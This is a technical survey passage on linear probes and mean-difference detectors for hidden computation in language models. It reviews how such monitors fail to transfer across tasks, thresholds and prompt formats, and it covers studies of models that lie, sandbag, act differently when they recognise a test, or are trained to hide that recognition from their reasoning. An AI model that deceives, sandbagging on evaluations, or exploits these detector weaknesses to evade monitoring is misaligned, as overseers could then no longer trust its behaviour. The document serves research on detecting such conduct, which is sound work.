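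On problems with four or more calculations, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results. The model may have skipped or compressed the earlier steps, or stored them in a form that the methods missed. Failing to detect computation therefore doesn't show that none took place. When a probe does detect something, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* recommends treating the result as a prediction until an intervention confirms it.

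Mehrafarin and Konstas took their probe labels from such an intervention, which copies activations from written reasoning into direct-answer runs. Over 25 tasks, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, although one Qwen probe scored only 0.52. Llama solved 0.4% of one set of multi-step arithmetic problems when it had to answer directly, but the probe for that task reached 0.88. The probe can't have been detecting questions that Llama could answer directly, because there were almost none. However, the activations come from runs in which the model wrote out its steps, so the result doesn't show that a probe would work as well on computation that the model never wrote out.

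## Testing detectors on tasks they were not built on

Researchers usually test a detector on new questions from the task they built it on. A general detector of hidden computation is useful only if it works on tasks without labelled runs, since researchers could train a separate detector for each task that has them. In published tests, most detectors still do better than guessing on a new task, but they lose much of their accuracy, and a threshold set on the old task can stop working altogether. Most of these tests concern deception and similar properties, and only two come close to hidden computation.

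### How the test works

Suppose a researcher has labelled runs for five silent tasks. The researcher sets one task aside, builds the direction from the other four, and uses held-out runs from those four to choose the layer, token, penalty and threshold. The researcher then scores the fifth task without changing anything, including the averages and standard deviations used to standardise the activations, and repeats the procedure with each of the other tasks left out in turn.

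Using the fifth task's labels for even one choice weakens the test. For example, reporting the score from whichever layer did best on that task shows how well a detector could do with some of the task's labels, which a monitor wouldn't have. Several of the results below are optimistic for this reason.

Studies also use "out of distribution" for changes of different sizes. In the copying task, the smallest change would be new sentences and sums in the same prompt. A larger one would be new wording, such as "copy this out and do the sum in your head". A new task might replace the sum with counting the letters in a word. A new way of eliciting the behaviour would be to drop the instruction and ask a question that requires a silent sum. This last change matters most for monitoring, since nobody will have told the model to work silently.

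### A grid of tasks

The results fit in a grid, with a row for each task used to build a detector and a column for each task used to test it. This one contains invented AUROCs:

| Built on | Sum while copying | Sum over dots | Silent letter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum while copying | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Sum over dots | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Silent letter count | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The diagonal shows how each detector scores on new questions from the task it was built on. The copying detector scores only 0.58 on letter counts, but a detector built on letter counts scores 0.90, so the activations contain a usable signal that the copying detector misses. The copying detector also does better on dots than the dots detector does on copying, so the grid isn't symmetric. The six scores off the diagonal average 0.65, but they aren't six independent tests because they come from only three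 tasks.

Mehrafarin and Konstas produced a real grid of this kind with 25 tasks. They took their probes for whether a copied activation leads to the right answer, refitted each one on all the questions in its own task and scored it on the other 24. These are the average AUROCs:

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task with the same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
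| A task with a different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |

In each model, 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks scored above chance. On average, a probe tested on a different task kept slightly less than half of its advantage over guessing. Probes did slightly better when the two tasks shared a type of reasoning. This difference is unlikely to be luck, since none of 100,000 random shuffles of the types among the tasks produced one as large.

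Position in the reasoning explains little of the probes' transfer to other tasks. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe might transfer just by detecting how early an activation comes. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this by training control probes on labels that kept only the success rate at each position. On other tasks, these controls had average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

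Probes transferred poorly between arithmetic and other types of reasoning. In Llama, probes from the three arithmetic tasks averaged 0.55–0.60 on other types, and probes from other types averaged 0.55–0.63 on arithmetic. Transfer among the non-arithmetic types was 0.62–0.75. The researchers suggest that multi-step calculation may have its own structure, but the arithmetic tasks were also the only ones with numeric answers, so the answer format could explain the gap. In either case, a detector built on hidden arithmetic might miss other kinds of hidden computation.

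### A layer that looks perfect on the old task

A detector's layer can determine whether it transfers to a new task, and results on the original task may not show which layers will fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple factual statements at each layer. The probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

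A common rule for choosing a probe's layer is to take the earliest one with the highest validation score, but here that rule could easily pick one of the bad layers. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared deception probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. The rule would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, but the researchers used a separate role-play dataset to choose layers 22 and 36 instead.

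Detectors can transfer worse at later layers than at early ones. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) built a mean-difference vector from words shown on their own and tested it on different words in ordinary sentences. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for new words shown alone. Across 12 models, moving to sentences lowered the AUROC by at most 0.04 at a similarly chosen layer. In deeper layers, the vector built from isolated words did much worse than one built from words in sentences, because the activation there also reflects the surrounding text. A researcher with several labelled tasks could set one aside for the final test, then choose the layer by building detectors on some of the other tasks and testing them on the rest.

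### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

As in the earlier copying example, a new prompt format can add the same amount to every score. This leaves AUROC unchanged, but how badly the old threshold fails depends on the size of the shift.

Take scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for ordinary runs and 2 for runs with hidden computation. A threshold of 1 then gives these results:

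| Change in every score | AUROC | True positive rate | True negative rate | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 0.71 |
| +1.5 | 0.92 | 99% | 31% | 0.31 |
| +3 | 0.92 | over 99% | 2% | 0.02 |

The true negative rate is the share of ordinary runs that the detector doesn't flag. Multiplying it by the true positive rate gives a score that both missed cases and false alarms lower. A detector that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that flags everything scores 0.

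*Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for intent on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. An attention probe had the best average AUROC, 0.918 across the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The paper also combined the scores from all seven into a single ranking, which tests whether a given score means the same thing in each dataset. For a small neural network, AUROC averaged 0.844 within datasets but fell to 0.747 on the combined ranking. A linear probe reached 0.845 on the combined ranking. Each probe was retrained for each held-out dataset, so some of the mismatch in scores may come from retraining and not from the data.

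A threshold set for one type of detector also cannot be reused for another. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that logistic regression puts its boundary at a score of zero, while a raw projection along the mean difference has no natural zero.

One fix that needs no labels is to subtract the new task's average activation, but this works only if hidden computation is as common on the new task as on the old one. In the example above, the threshold of 1 is also the average score when half the runs contain hidden computation. If only 1% of the new runs do, the average is just 0.02 above that of the ordinary runs, and a threshold placed there flags 49% of the ordinary runs. It is better to collect runs on the new task that are known to be ordinary and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. With these scores, that threshold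 would catch 37% of the runs with hidden computation. If hidden computation is rare enough, unlabelled runs would work almost as well as ordinary ones.

### Nine tasks on reasoning traces

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks about the reasoning that models write, each with tests inside and outside the training distribution. Seven are yes-or-no predictions, scored by the product of the true positive and true negative rates. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data and then kept it fixed.

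They compared a linear probe, an attention probe and a probe that uses a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all zero. They also tested a classifier that uses only word frequencies in the chain of thought, and several monitors in which GPT-5.2 reads the chain of thought. They didn't test a mean-difference vector.

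Outside the training distribution, all three probes and the word classifier beat every GPT-5.2 monitor on average across the seven tasks. Seven tasks are too few to make this ranking firm, and no method did best on all of them. The results for individual tasks are more informative than the average because the detectors fail in different ways on different tasks.

The probes did best at predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers labelled each partial chain of thought by letting the model continue it 50 times, and kept only the chains where at least 45 continuations agreed. They balanced the test set by length, since long chains are more likely to be near their end. All the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on maths puzzles after training on non-mathematical tasks, while the monitors did worse than guessing. Monitors that gave a confidence score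 predicted an imminent stop for 93% of the chains, though only half were about to stop.

Another task was to predict whether Gemma 3 27B would use a self-deletion command in its next reply, after a user had repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong. The linear and sparse-autoencoder probes had the highest products, but the attention probe and the confidence monitors had similar AUROCs. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the difference in products to poor thresholds. The validation sets contained only 32 and 52 conversations, so a few unusual ones could have changed a threshold substantially.

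For both of these tasks, "out of distribution" means that the training and validation data changed while the test set stayed the same. For the other tasks, the test set changed. In one of them, a method reads a chain of thought and predicts whether it will raise or lower the confidence that Qwen reports afterwards. Probes trained on ethical dilemmas scored close to zero on maths puzzles, far below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The attention probe still had an AUROC of 0.6, so its scores contained a weak signal that was lost when its threshold was applied.

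The same problem appears in sycophancy detection, where a method has to tell whether a model agreed with a user because the user had stated an opinion. The linear probe started from a higher score, 0.81 on moral dilemmas, but fell to about chance when the question was whether a comment was sarcastic. AUROC fell less, and the researchers again attribute much of the drop in score to the threshold. They also found that the model's uncertainty about its answer, measured by making it answer at each sentence of its reasoning, gave an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm test without a probe. A probe could therefore do well on this task by detecting uncertainty.

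A detector can score higher on new data. In one task, the prompt claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and detectors had to tell whether the model had relied on this hint. The attention probe's score rose from 0.60 on familiar questions to 0.67 on questions about everyday physics. The word classifier's score fell from 0.65 to 0.40, and that of a GPT-5.2 monitor given no examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46.

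### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Research on deception more directly tests whether a detector still works when researchers elicit a behaviour in a new way. A researcher can build the detector on examples where the model was told to lie, which gives clean labels, and then test it on examples where the model lies without being told to.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on Llama 3.3 70B. In their training data, the model's response was always a true statement, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the", and only the preceding instruction to be honest or dishonest varied. They discarded the last five tokens of each response so that the probe couldn't use the truth of the finished statement. Their logistic probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing a safety evaluation, but it also flagged some completely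 honest responses.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 logistic probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on separate deception datasets to find which choices in this design matter most. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options they tried. They compared only three layers of Gemma, starting at layer 20, and including very early layers would probably increase the layer's share.

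No pair of instructions worked well on all ten datasets. The original pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the pair that did best on validation data averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit for those pairs. The largest gain was on questions where the model is under pressure to misstate facts it can otherwise state correctly. The original probe scored 0.374 on these questions, and a probe built from instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

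Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations for those nine therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses, but a universal direction mostly failed to capture it. Some of that information may be specific to each dataset.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer in both directions. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave Llama 3.1 70B an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. The AUROCs of the logistic probes form a small grid:

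| Built on | Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Spontaneous lies | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The 0.92 comes from a probe trained at the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the response, which worked better than training on the response. Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous lies generalise better because those lies leave subtler traces. The labels may also have helped, since a language model assigned them after reading each answer. The labels for instructed lies came from the instruction, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect the instruction.

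Transfer was much worse when the probe had to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers. A probe built on instructed lies correctly classified 99.5% of spontaneous honest answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A shift in scores between instructed and spontaneous answers could produce this pattern, as in the threshold example, so new thresholds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

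### Lies told in character

Role-play is even harder for detectors, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist says false things that fit its instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half the answers as an ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers tested whether existing probes ranked true answers above false ones.

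In the first version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can separate the answers by detecting the character prompt. In the second, both answers follow the character prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe and training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
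| Principal component, almost the same data | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression, answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Logistic regression, DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Difference between "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| New logistic probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two rows are close to a controlled comparison of methods. The training instructions differ by one word ("dishonest" or "untruthful"), and the principal-component direction still works when the prompt changes, while the logistic direction falls below chance. However, the two probes may also use different layers, and a principal component isn't the same as a mean difference.

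The training data seem to matter more than the method, since logistic regression gave both the best result in the table and some of the worst. The new probe's training set includes questions with instructions to answer wrongly, so following instructions is no longer the same as telling the truth.

### Detecting that a model has recognised a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. Recognition that doesn't appear in the model's reasoning is much closer to hidden computation than a visible lie is, although it doesn't involve an intermediate value.

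Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a mean-difference vector from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained a statement such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other a statement such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used the vector as a detector on four datasets without such statements: WildChat, which contains real conversations, and the benchmarks GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MASK. They calibrated the detector on 400 prompts from WildChat, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and tested it on WildChat and MASK.

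In all six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, but it was below 0.5 at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron 49B, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later layers. A random direction did not separate the datasets in the same way. Still, the label in this test is the dataset a prompt came from, and WildChat and MASK differ in much more than whether someone is testing the model.

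Heidari and colleagues also compared the scores with what the models wrote about being tested. The absolute rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the highest value was no better than a random direction could produce. The models rarely mentioned being tested, so this result is little evidence about whether the vector detects awareness that they don't mention.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model that provides the missing labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that write "§" in their answers whenever they think someone is evaluating them. Further training suppressed any mention of evaluation or of the symbol in the model's reasoning. The symbol then labels each response, and researchers can test whether a detector predicts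 it from activations recorded before it appears.

The label is imperfect because the symbol appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, even though the original model sometimes remarked that such requests looked like tests. There is still good evidence that the symbol depends on evaluation, since telling the model that it was not under evaluation cut the symbol's rate to below 1% on every dataset tested this way.

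Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear detectors on the original Qwen model and applied them to the fine-tuned one. Four were mean differences between contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The other six came from the original model's written reasoning. For each of three labels (recognising a test question, recognising the intent to evaluate, or either one), they computed a mean difference and trained a classifier, so the two methods can be compared directly on the same labels.

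The best position was just before the model began to reason. These are the AUROCs there for two of the mean-difference detectors:

| Test data | From 16 prompt pairs | From reasoning that recognises a test |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The detector in the right-hand column had the highest median of all ten detectors, including the three trained classifiers. One of those classifiers had the lowest median of the six detectors built from reasoning, at 0.477. At the start of the reasoning, a mean difference again had the highest median, at 0.641.

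The lead depends on very little data, though. On EvalAwareBench and Triggers, the best detector was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On BIG-Bench Hard, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so good scores there may have nothing to do with recognising a test. WildChat is the only remaining dataset without either problem. The researchers also picked the best of ten detectors and 11 positions after seeing the results.

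In one study, the 16-pair vector could separate benchmark prompts from real conversations in six models, but in the other it was close to chance at predicting whether a model had treated a particular prompt as a test. The studies used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but a vector that identifies the type of prompt doesn't necessarily detect whether the model treats it as a test.

The Jacobian lens, which needs no labelled examples, did slightly better than all ten. It resembles the logit lens but also accounts for the average effect of the layers that follow. Its best readout scored each activation by the weight it gave to words about evaluation compared with words about deployment, and had a median AUROC of 0.717. This figure is optimistic too, because the readout was the best of 22.

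### Mean difference or trained probe on new data

Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B on four held-out datasets covering three properties. They tried each method with the activation at the last token and with an average over tokens, and also tested an attention probe. This table gives the winner on each dataset:

| Held-out data | Property | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
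| AI Liar, 54 examples | Deception | Mean difference, averaged over tokens | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying, 742 examples | Deception | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.706 |
| Anthropic-HH, 2,984 examples | High-stakes situation | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.774 |
| Arithmetic claims, 1,000 examples | Sycophancy | Mean difference, last token | 0.879 |

The mean difference did better than logistic regression on the two datasets most like the training data. In AI Liar, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the context differs. The arithmetic examples use the same template as the training examples about cities, companies and translations. Logistic regression did better where the format changed more, though only slightly on the largest dataset, where the mean difference scored 0.737. The researchers chose each layer by how well the mean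 difference did on the training data, which may have slightly favoured that method.

The choice of tokens mattered as much as the choice of method. On Anthropic-HH, both detectors scored about 0.69 at the last token, because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. On sycophancy, the last token worked best, because the replies share a template and differ mainly in their final word.

Other comparisons also found no overall winner. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the mean-difference method averaged 0.724 and the logistic probe 0.721 across four models and all the styles of medical text. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text, but the methods were about equally good at telling deceptive responses from honest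 ones. In the study by Moustafa and colleagues, logistic regression was clearly better on only one of the four kinds of lie.

The only direct result on hidden computation favours the mean difference, but it covers one model and the evidence is convincing on only one dataset. It concerns whether the model recognises that it is being tested. None of these studies builds both detectors on one silent calculation and scores them on another, so it is unknown which would transfer better between silent sums and silent lookups.

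## When a detector reads the task instead of the computation

A detector responds to whatever feature of the activations correlates with its labels, so it can score well on tests for hidden computation without detecting the computation itself. Choosing between a mean difference and a trained probe doesn't solve this, because both learn from the same runs and labels. If a confound always accompanies the computation in those runs, neither method can separate the two.

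### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qwen3-14B's activations differ between three kinds of reasoning. The paper uses 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from patterns) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A logistic probe on the last token of the prompt, at layer 32 of 40, identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

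A probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100%. This is effectively the same probe, since every LogiQA question counts as deduction and no other question does. The number of answer options can't fully explain the score. αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, but the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. Those two benchmarks differ in topic, vocabulary and layout.

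The researchers then tried to remove the effect of format. They used a linear regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explained all of the separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because dataset and kind of reasoning coincide exactly. In the earlier example of a steering vector for a silent sum, the average activation was (4, 5) for runs with the sum and (1, 1) for runs without it. A regression whose only input is the run's dataset predicts exactly these averages, and subtracting them leaves both sets with an average of (0, 0). The mean difference is then zero, and so is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ. Logistic regression starts with a step along the mean difference, so it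 stays at its starting point. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al.) describes a related transformation that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept.

Accuracy would therefore have dropped to chance even if Qwen reasoned in three completely different ways. The experiment shows that this design can't separate format from reasoning, and it leaves open whether the model's reasoning differs. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length. But removing response length could also remove genuine signal, since different kinds of reasoning may need answers of different lengths.

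They also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind. The intended description was the closest match in 42.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, but with several hundred answers, 42.5% is well above the 33.3% expected by chance.

In their steering test, they added the mean difference between two kinds of reasoning while the model retried up to 15 questions it had got wrong, and it got 40.0% of them right. As a control, they repeated the test with 20 random directions of the same strength. The average was 31.7%, so most of the apparent improvement doesn't depend on the direction. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the steering vector, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

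This test could easily have missed a real effect, though. With 15 questions, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 20 random directions, p falls below 0.05 only if the steering vector beats all of them. Even if the model does use such a direction, steering the model towards another kind of reasoning might not correct its mistakes.

### Varying the format separately

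To separate format from the property of interest, a researcher has to vary them independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect that a prompt is a test. One set of prompts came from ordinary chats, and Devbunova had another model rewrite them as benchmark questions. This table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B:

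| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Ordinary chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe detects format. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its output, so it wasn't responding to formal language.

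The second probe no longer depends on the layout, but it may still be detecting something other than tests. All the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, and all the chats, rewritten or not, came from another. The probe could have learned to tell the two datasets apart. Testing it on conversations from a third source would help settle this.

Mean-difference vectors have the same problem. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, took identical task texts and added one of six announcements of a test or one of six descriptions of ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairings gave a mean-difference vector. Vectors from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for vectors from different pairings. A component shared by all pairings accounted for 27% of the variance in the directions, and nearly all the rest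 was specific to the wording of either the announcement or the description.

More examples wouldn't have fixed this, since a single task already gave almost the same vector as the full set. A researcher building a vector for silent sums should therefore phrase the instruction in a dozen ways before collecting more sums.

### Evidence left in the text

The text a probe is tested on sometimes reveals the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. The system prompt may tell the model how to behave, or the model's written reasoning may mention the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), sycophancy and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

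They also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it, which is closer to hidden computation. The probes' AUROC on these models was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the tests with the evidence left in. But training may have changed how the models represent the behaviour, so a probe built on the trained models might still detect it.

It's hard to say how much of a probe's original score came from the text. If the researchers only dropped the activations at the tokens containing the evidence, attention could already have copied that evidence to later tokens, and the fall in AUROC would understate how much the probe relied on the text. Some of the dropped activations may also have contained a signal of the computation itself, in which case the fall would overstate it.

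*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports a larger drop. The AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. The study describes the probes as keyword counters, but a probe that only counted keywords should score about 0.5 once they are removed. A score below 0.10 means the ranking was nearly reversed, so the edited malicious and harmless prompts must still have differed in some way that affected the probes. The study's other test is easier to interpret because its malicious and harmless prompts share a vocabulary and differ only in intent. Standard probes also had trouble telling those apart.

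### Two labels that agree on every training example

A label can also have two meanings that no training example separates. Jayabahu (2026) studied this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The prescribed answer therefore always matches the true value on ally trials and always differs from it on rival trials.

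Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A truth probe trained only on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. The same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the answer the task prescribes, because that answer is the opposite of the true one on rival trials, and reversing every label turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The true value was still in the activations, since a probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the extra data may account for some of the improvement.

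A mean-difference vector built on ally trials would have the same flaw. The true value is 1 in exactly the runs where the prescribed answer is 1, so a truth vector and an answer vector would be identical.

Testing a probe on more ally trials can't show which meaning it has learned. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu trained two truth probes on ally trials with different system prompts. Both were perfect on new ally trials with one of those prompts, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

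Because the prompt states the value, even the better probe may only detect a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version where the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the model worked the value out, although no model lied reliably in this version of the game.

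Questions like the Mozart one can have the same flaw. If every training question adds 93, a hidden value of 35 always goes with an answer of 128, so a detector for one also detects the other. Varying the number added separates them.

### Computed, copied or mixed

Merin uses a copy ceiling to measure how far copies of the inputs could explain a probe's result. The ceiling is the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches when given only the inputs. The probe receives each input digit as ten numbers, with a 1 in the digit's position and 0 in the others.

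Suppose the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd. A linear probe on the inputs gives each digit a score and adds the two scores. To label every sum correctly, it would have to score the odd sums (even + odd and odd + even) higher than the even sums (even + even and odd + odd). It can't, because the scores for the two odd combinations have the same total as the scores for the two even ones. The probe can therefore get at most three of these four equally common combinations right, so the copy ceiling is at most 75%. An accuracy of 75% on the model's activations would be no evidence of computation, but 95% would show that the model had combined the digits in some way.

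A model can combine two digits without adding them, since a general mixture can make a + b, a − b and many other functions readable at once. Merin tests for this by swapping the operation. If the model computes what the problem requires, a + b should stand out in addition problems and a − b in subtraction problems.

Merin first compared how accurately a probe could read each function. This failed in a case where Qwen2.5-7B was about to write the computed value, because the probe could read even random functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy. Merin then measured the share of the variance in the activations that each function explains, after removing what the inputs and the final answer explain.

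The main application was Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times. The problems had two steps, such as starting with 30 stickers, getting 30 more and using 13, so the model never had to write the intermediate total. These are the shares just before the last digit of the answer:

| Problem | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a + b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Needs a − b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

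The function that the problem needs leads by 0.2 and 0.7 points, and the average lead is 0.63 times that function's average share. Merin had required a ratio of at least 0.30, because the highest in 420 simulated mixtures without the computation was 0.19. So the signal follows the operation. But the answer is a + b − c, where c is the last number in the problem, so adding c to the answer also gives the total, a + b. Merin's test doesn't show whether the model computed the total on the way to the answer or the activation just combines the answer with a copy of c.

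### Re-testing a claim about when models calculate

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes to argue that models work out their answers while writing a chain of thought. They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and counted a value as computed only when probe accuracy passed 90%. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, the best probes read B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Accuracy reached nearly 100% once the model was writing.

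The 17.9% for A is probably the rate for guessing the most common digit, since five of the other eight models scored exactly 17.8%. The 50.5% for B is harder to interpret. No sum appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe couldn't have memorised that 2 + 3 is 5, but it could have used copies of the 2 and the 3. When the problem included an extra equation that the model didn't need, the probe read the unneeded value with 43.7% accuracy and B with 47.7%, so the early signal may have little to do with solving the problem.

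Merin repeated the test on the same model and read B with 64% accuracy before the chain of thought. That accuracy was higher than copies of the inputs could explain, but the operation swap was inconclusive. The difference between the two digits explained more variance than their sum did, even in problems that required the sum.

Without the right control, an intervention would also have suggested that the model computes B early. In a version with a shorter chain of thought, Merin replaced the part of the activation that encodes B with the same part from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's B in 30% of cases. This fell to 2% when Merin left the copied input digit unchanged, and rose to 96% when Merin replaced only that digit. With a written chain of thought, we can't tell from these tests whether the model has already computed B.

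They are more informative when the model has to answer at once. Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B, such as 2 + 4 and 1 + 5. If B alone moved from the second problem to the first, the model would answer 2 + 5 = 7, which is wrong for both. Merin replaced the activations at every layer for all five tokens between B's equation and the position just before the answer. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the activations at an input digit.

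The model therefore doesn't seem to store B by itself at those tokens, which fits the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues. The result is less clear for the final answer. When the two problems had different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, so the model may hold a weak early version of the final answer. These results come from one model and single-digit sums. A probe still read B with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the question, even though replacing the whole activation there had almost no effect on the answer.

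### Controls for a silent sum

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes in 2019. Noël describes the method as training the same probe once on real labels and once on randomised ones, then reporting the difference in accuracy, called selectivity. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising Hewitt and Liang, explains that the control is needed because accuracy depends both on what the activations encode and on what the probe can learn.

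Mean differences can fit random labels too. Suppose 300 activations each consist of 7,000 independent random numbers, and a researcher labels half of them as positive at random. The two groups' average scores along the mean difference will be almost ten standard deviations apart, but the AUROC on new activations will be 0.5. Held-out runs therefore expose the problem for both methods, if the runs really are new. If the copying task reuses sentences, a detector could score well by recognising them. To check for this, a researcher can assign each sentence a random label and keep it wherever the sentence appears. A held-out AUROC reliably above 0.5 must then come from recognising sentences.

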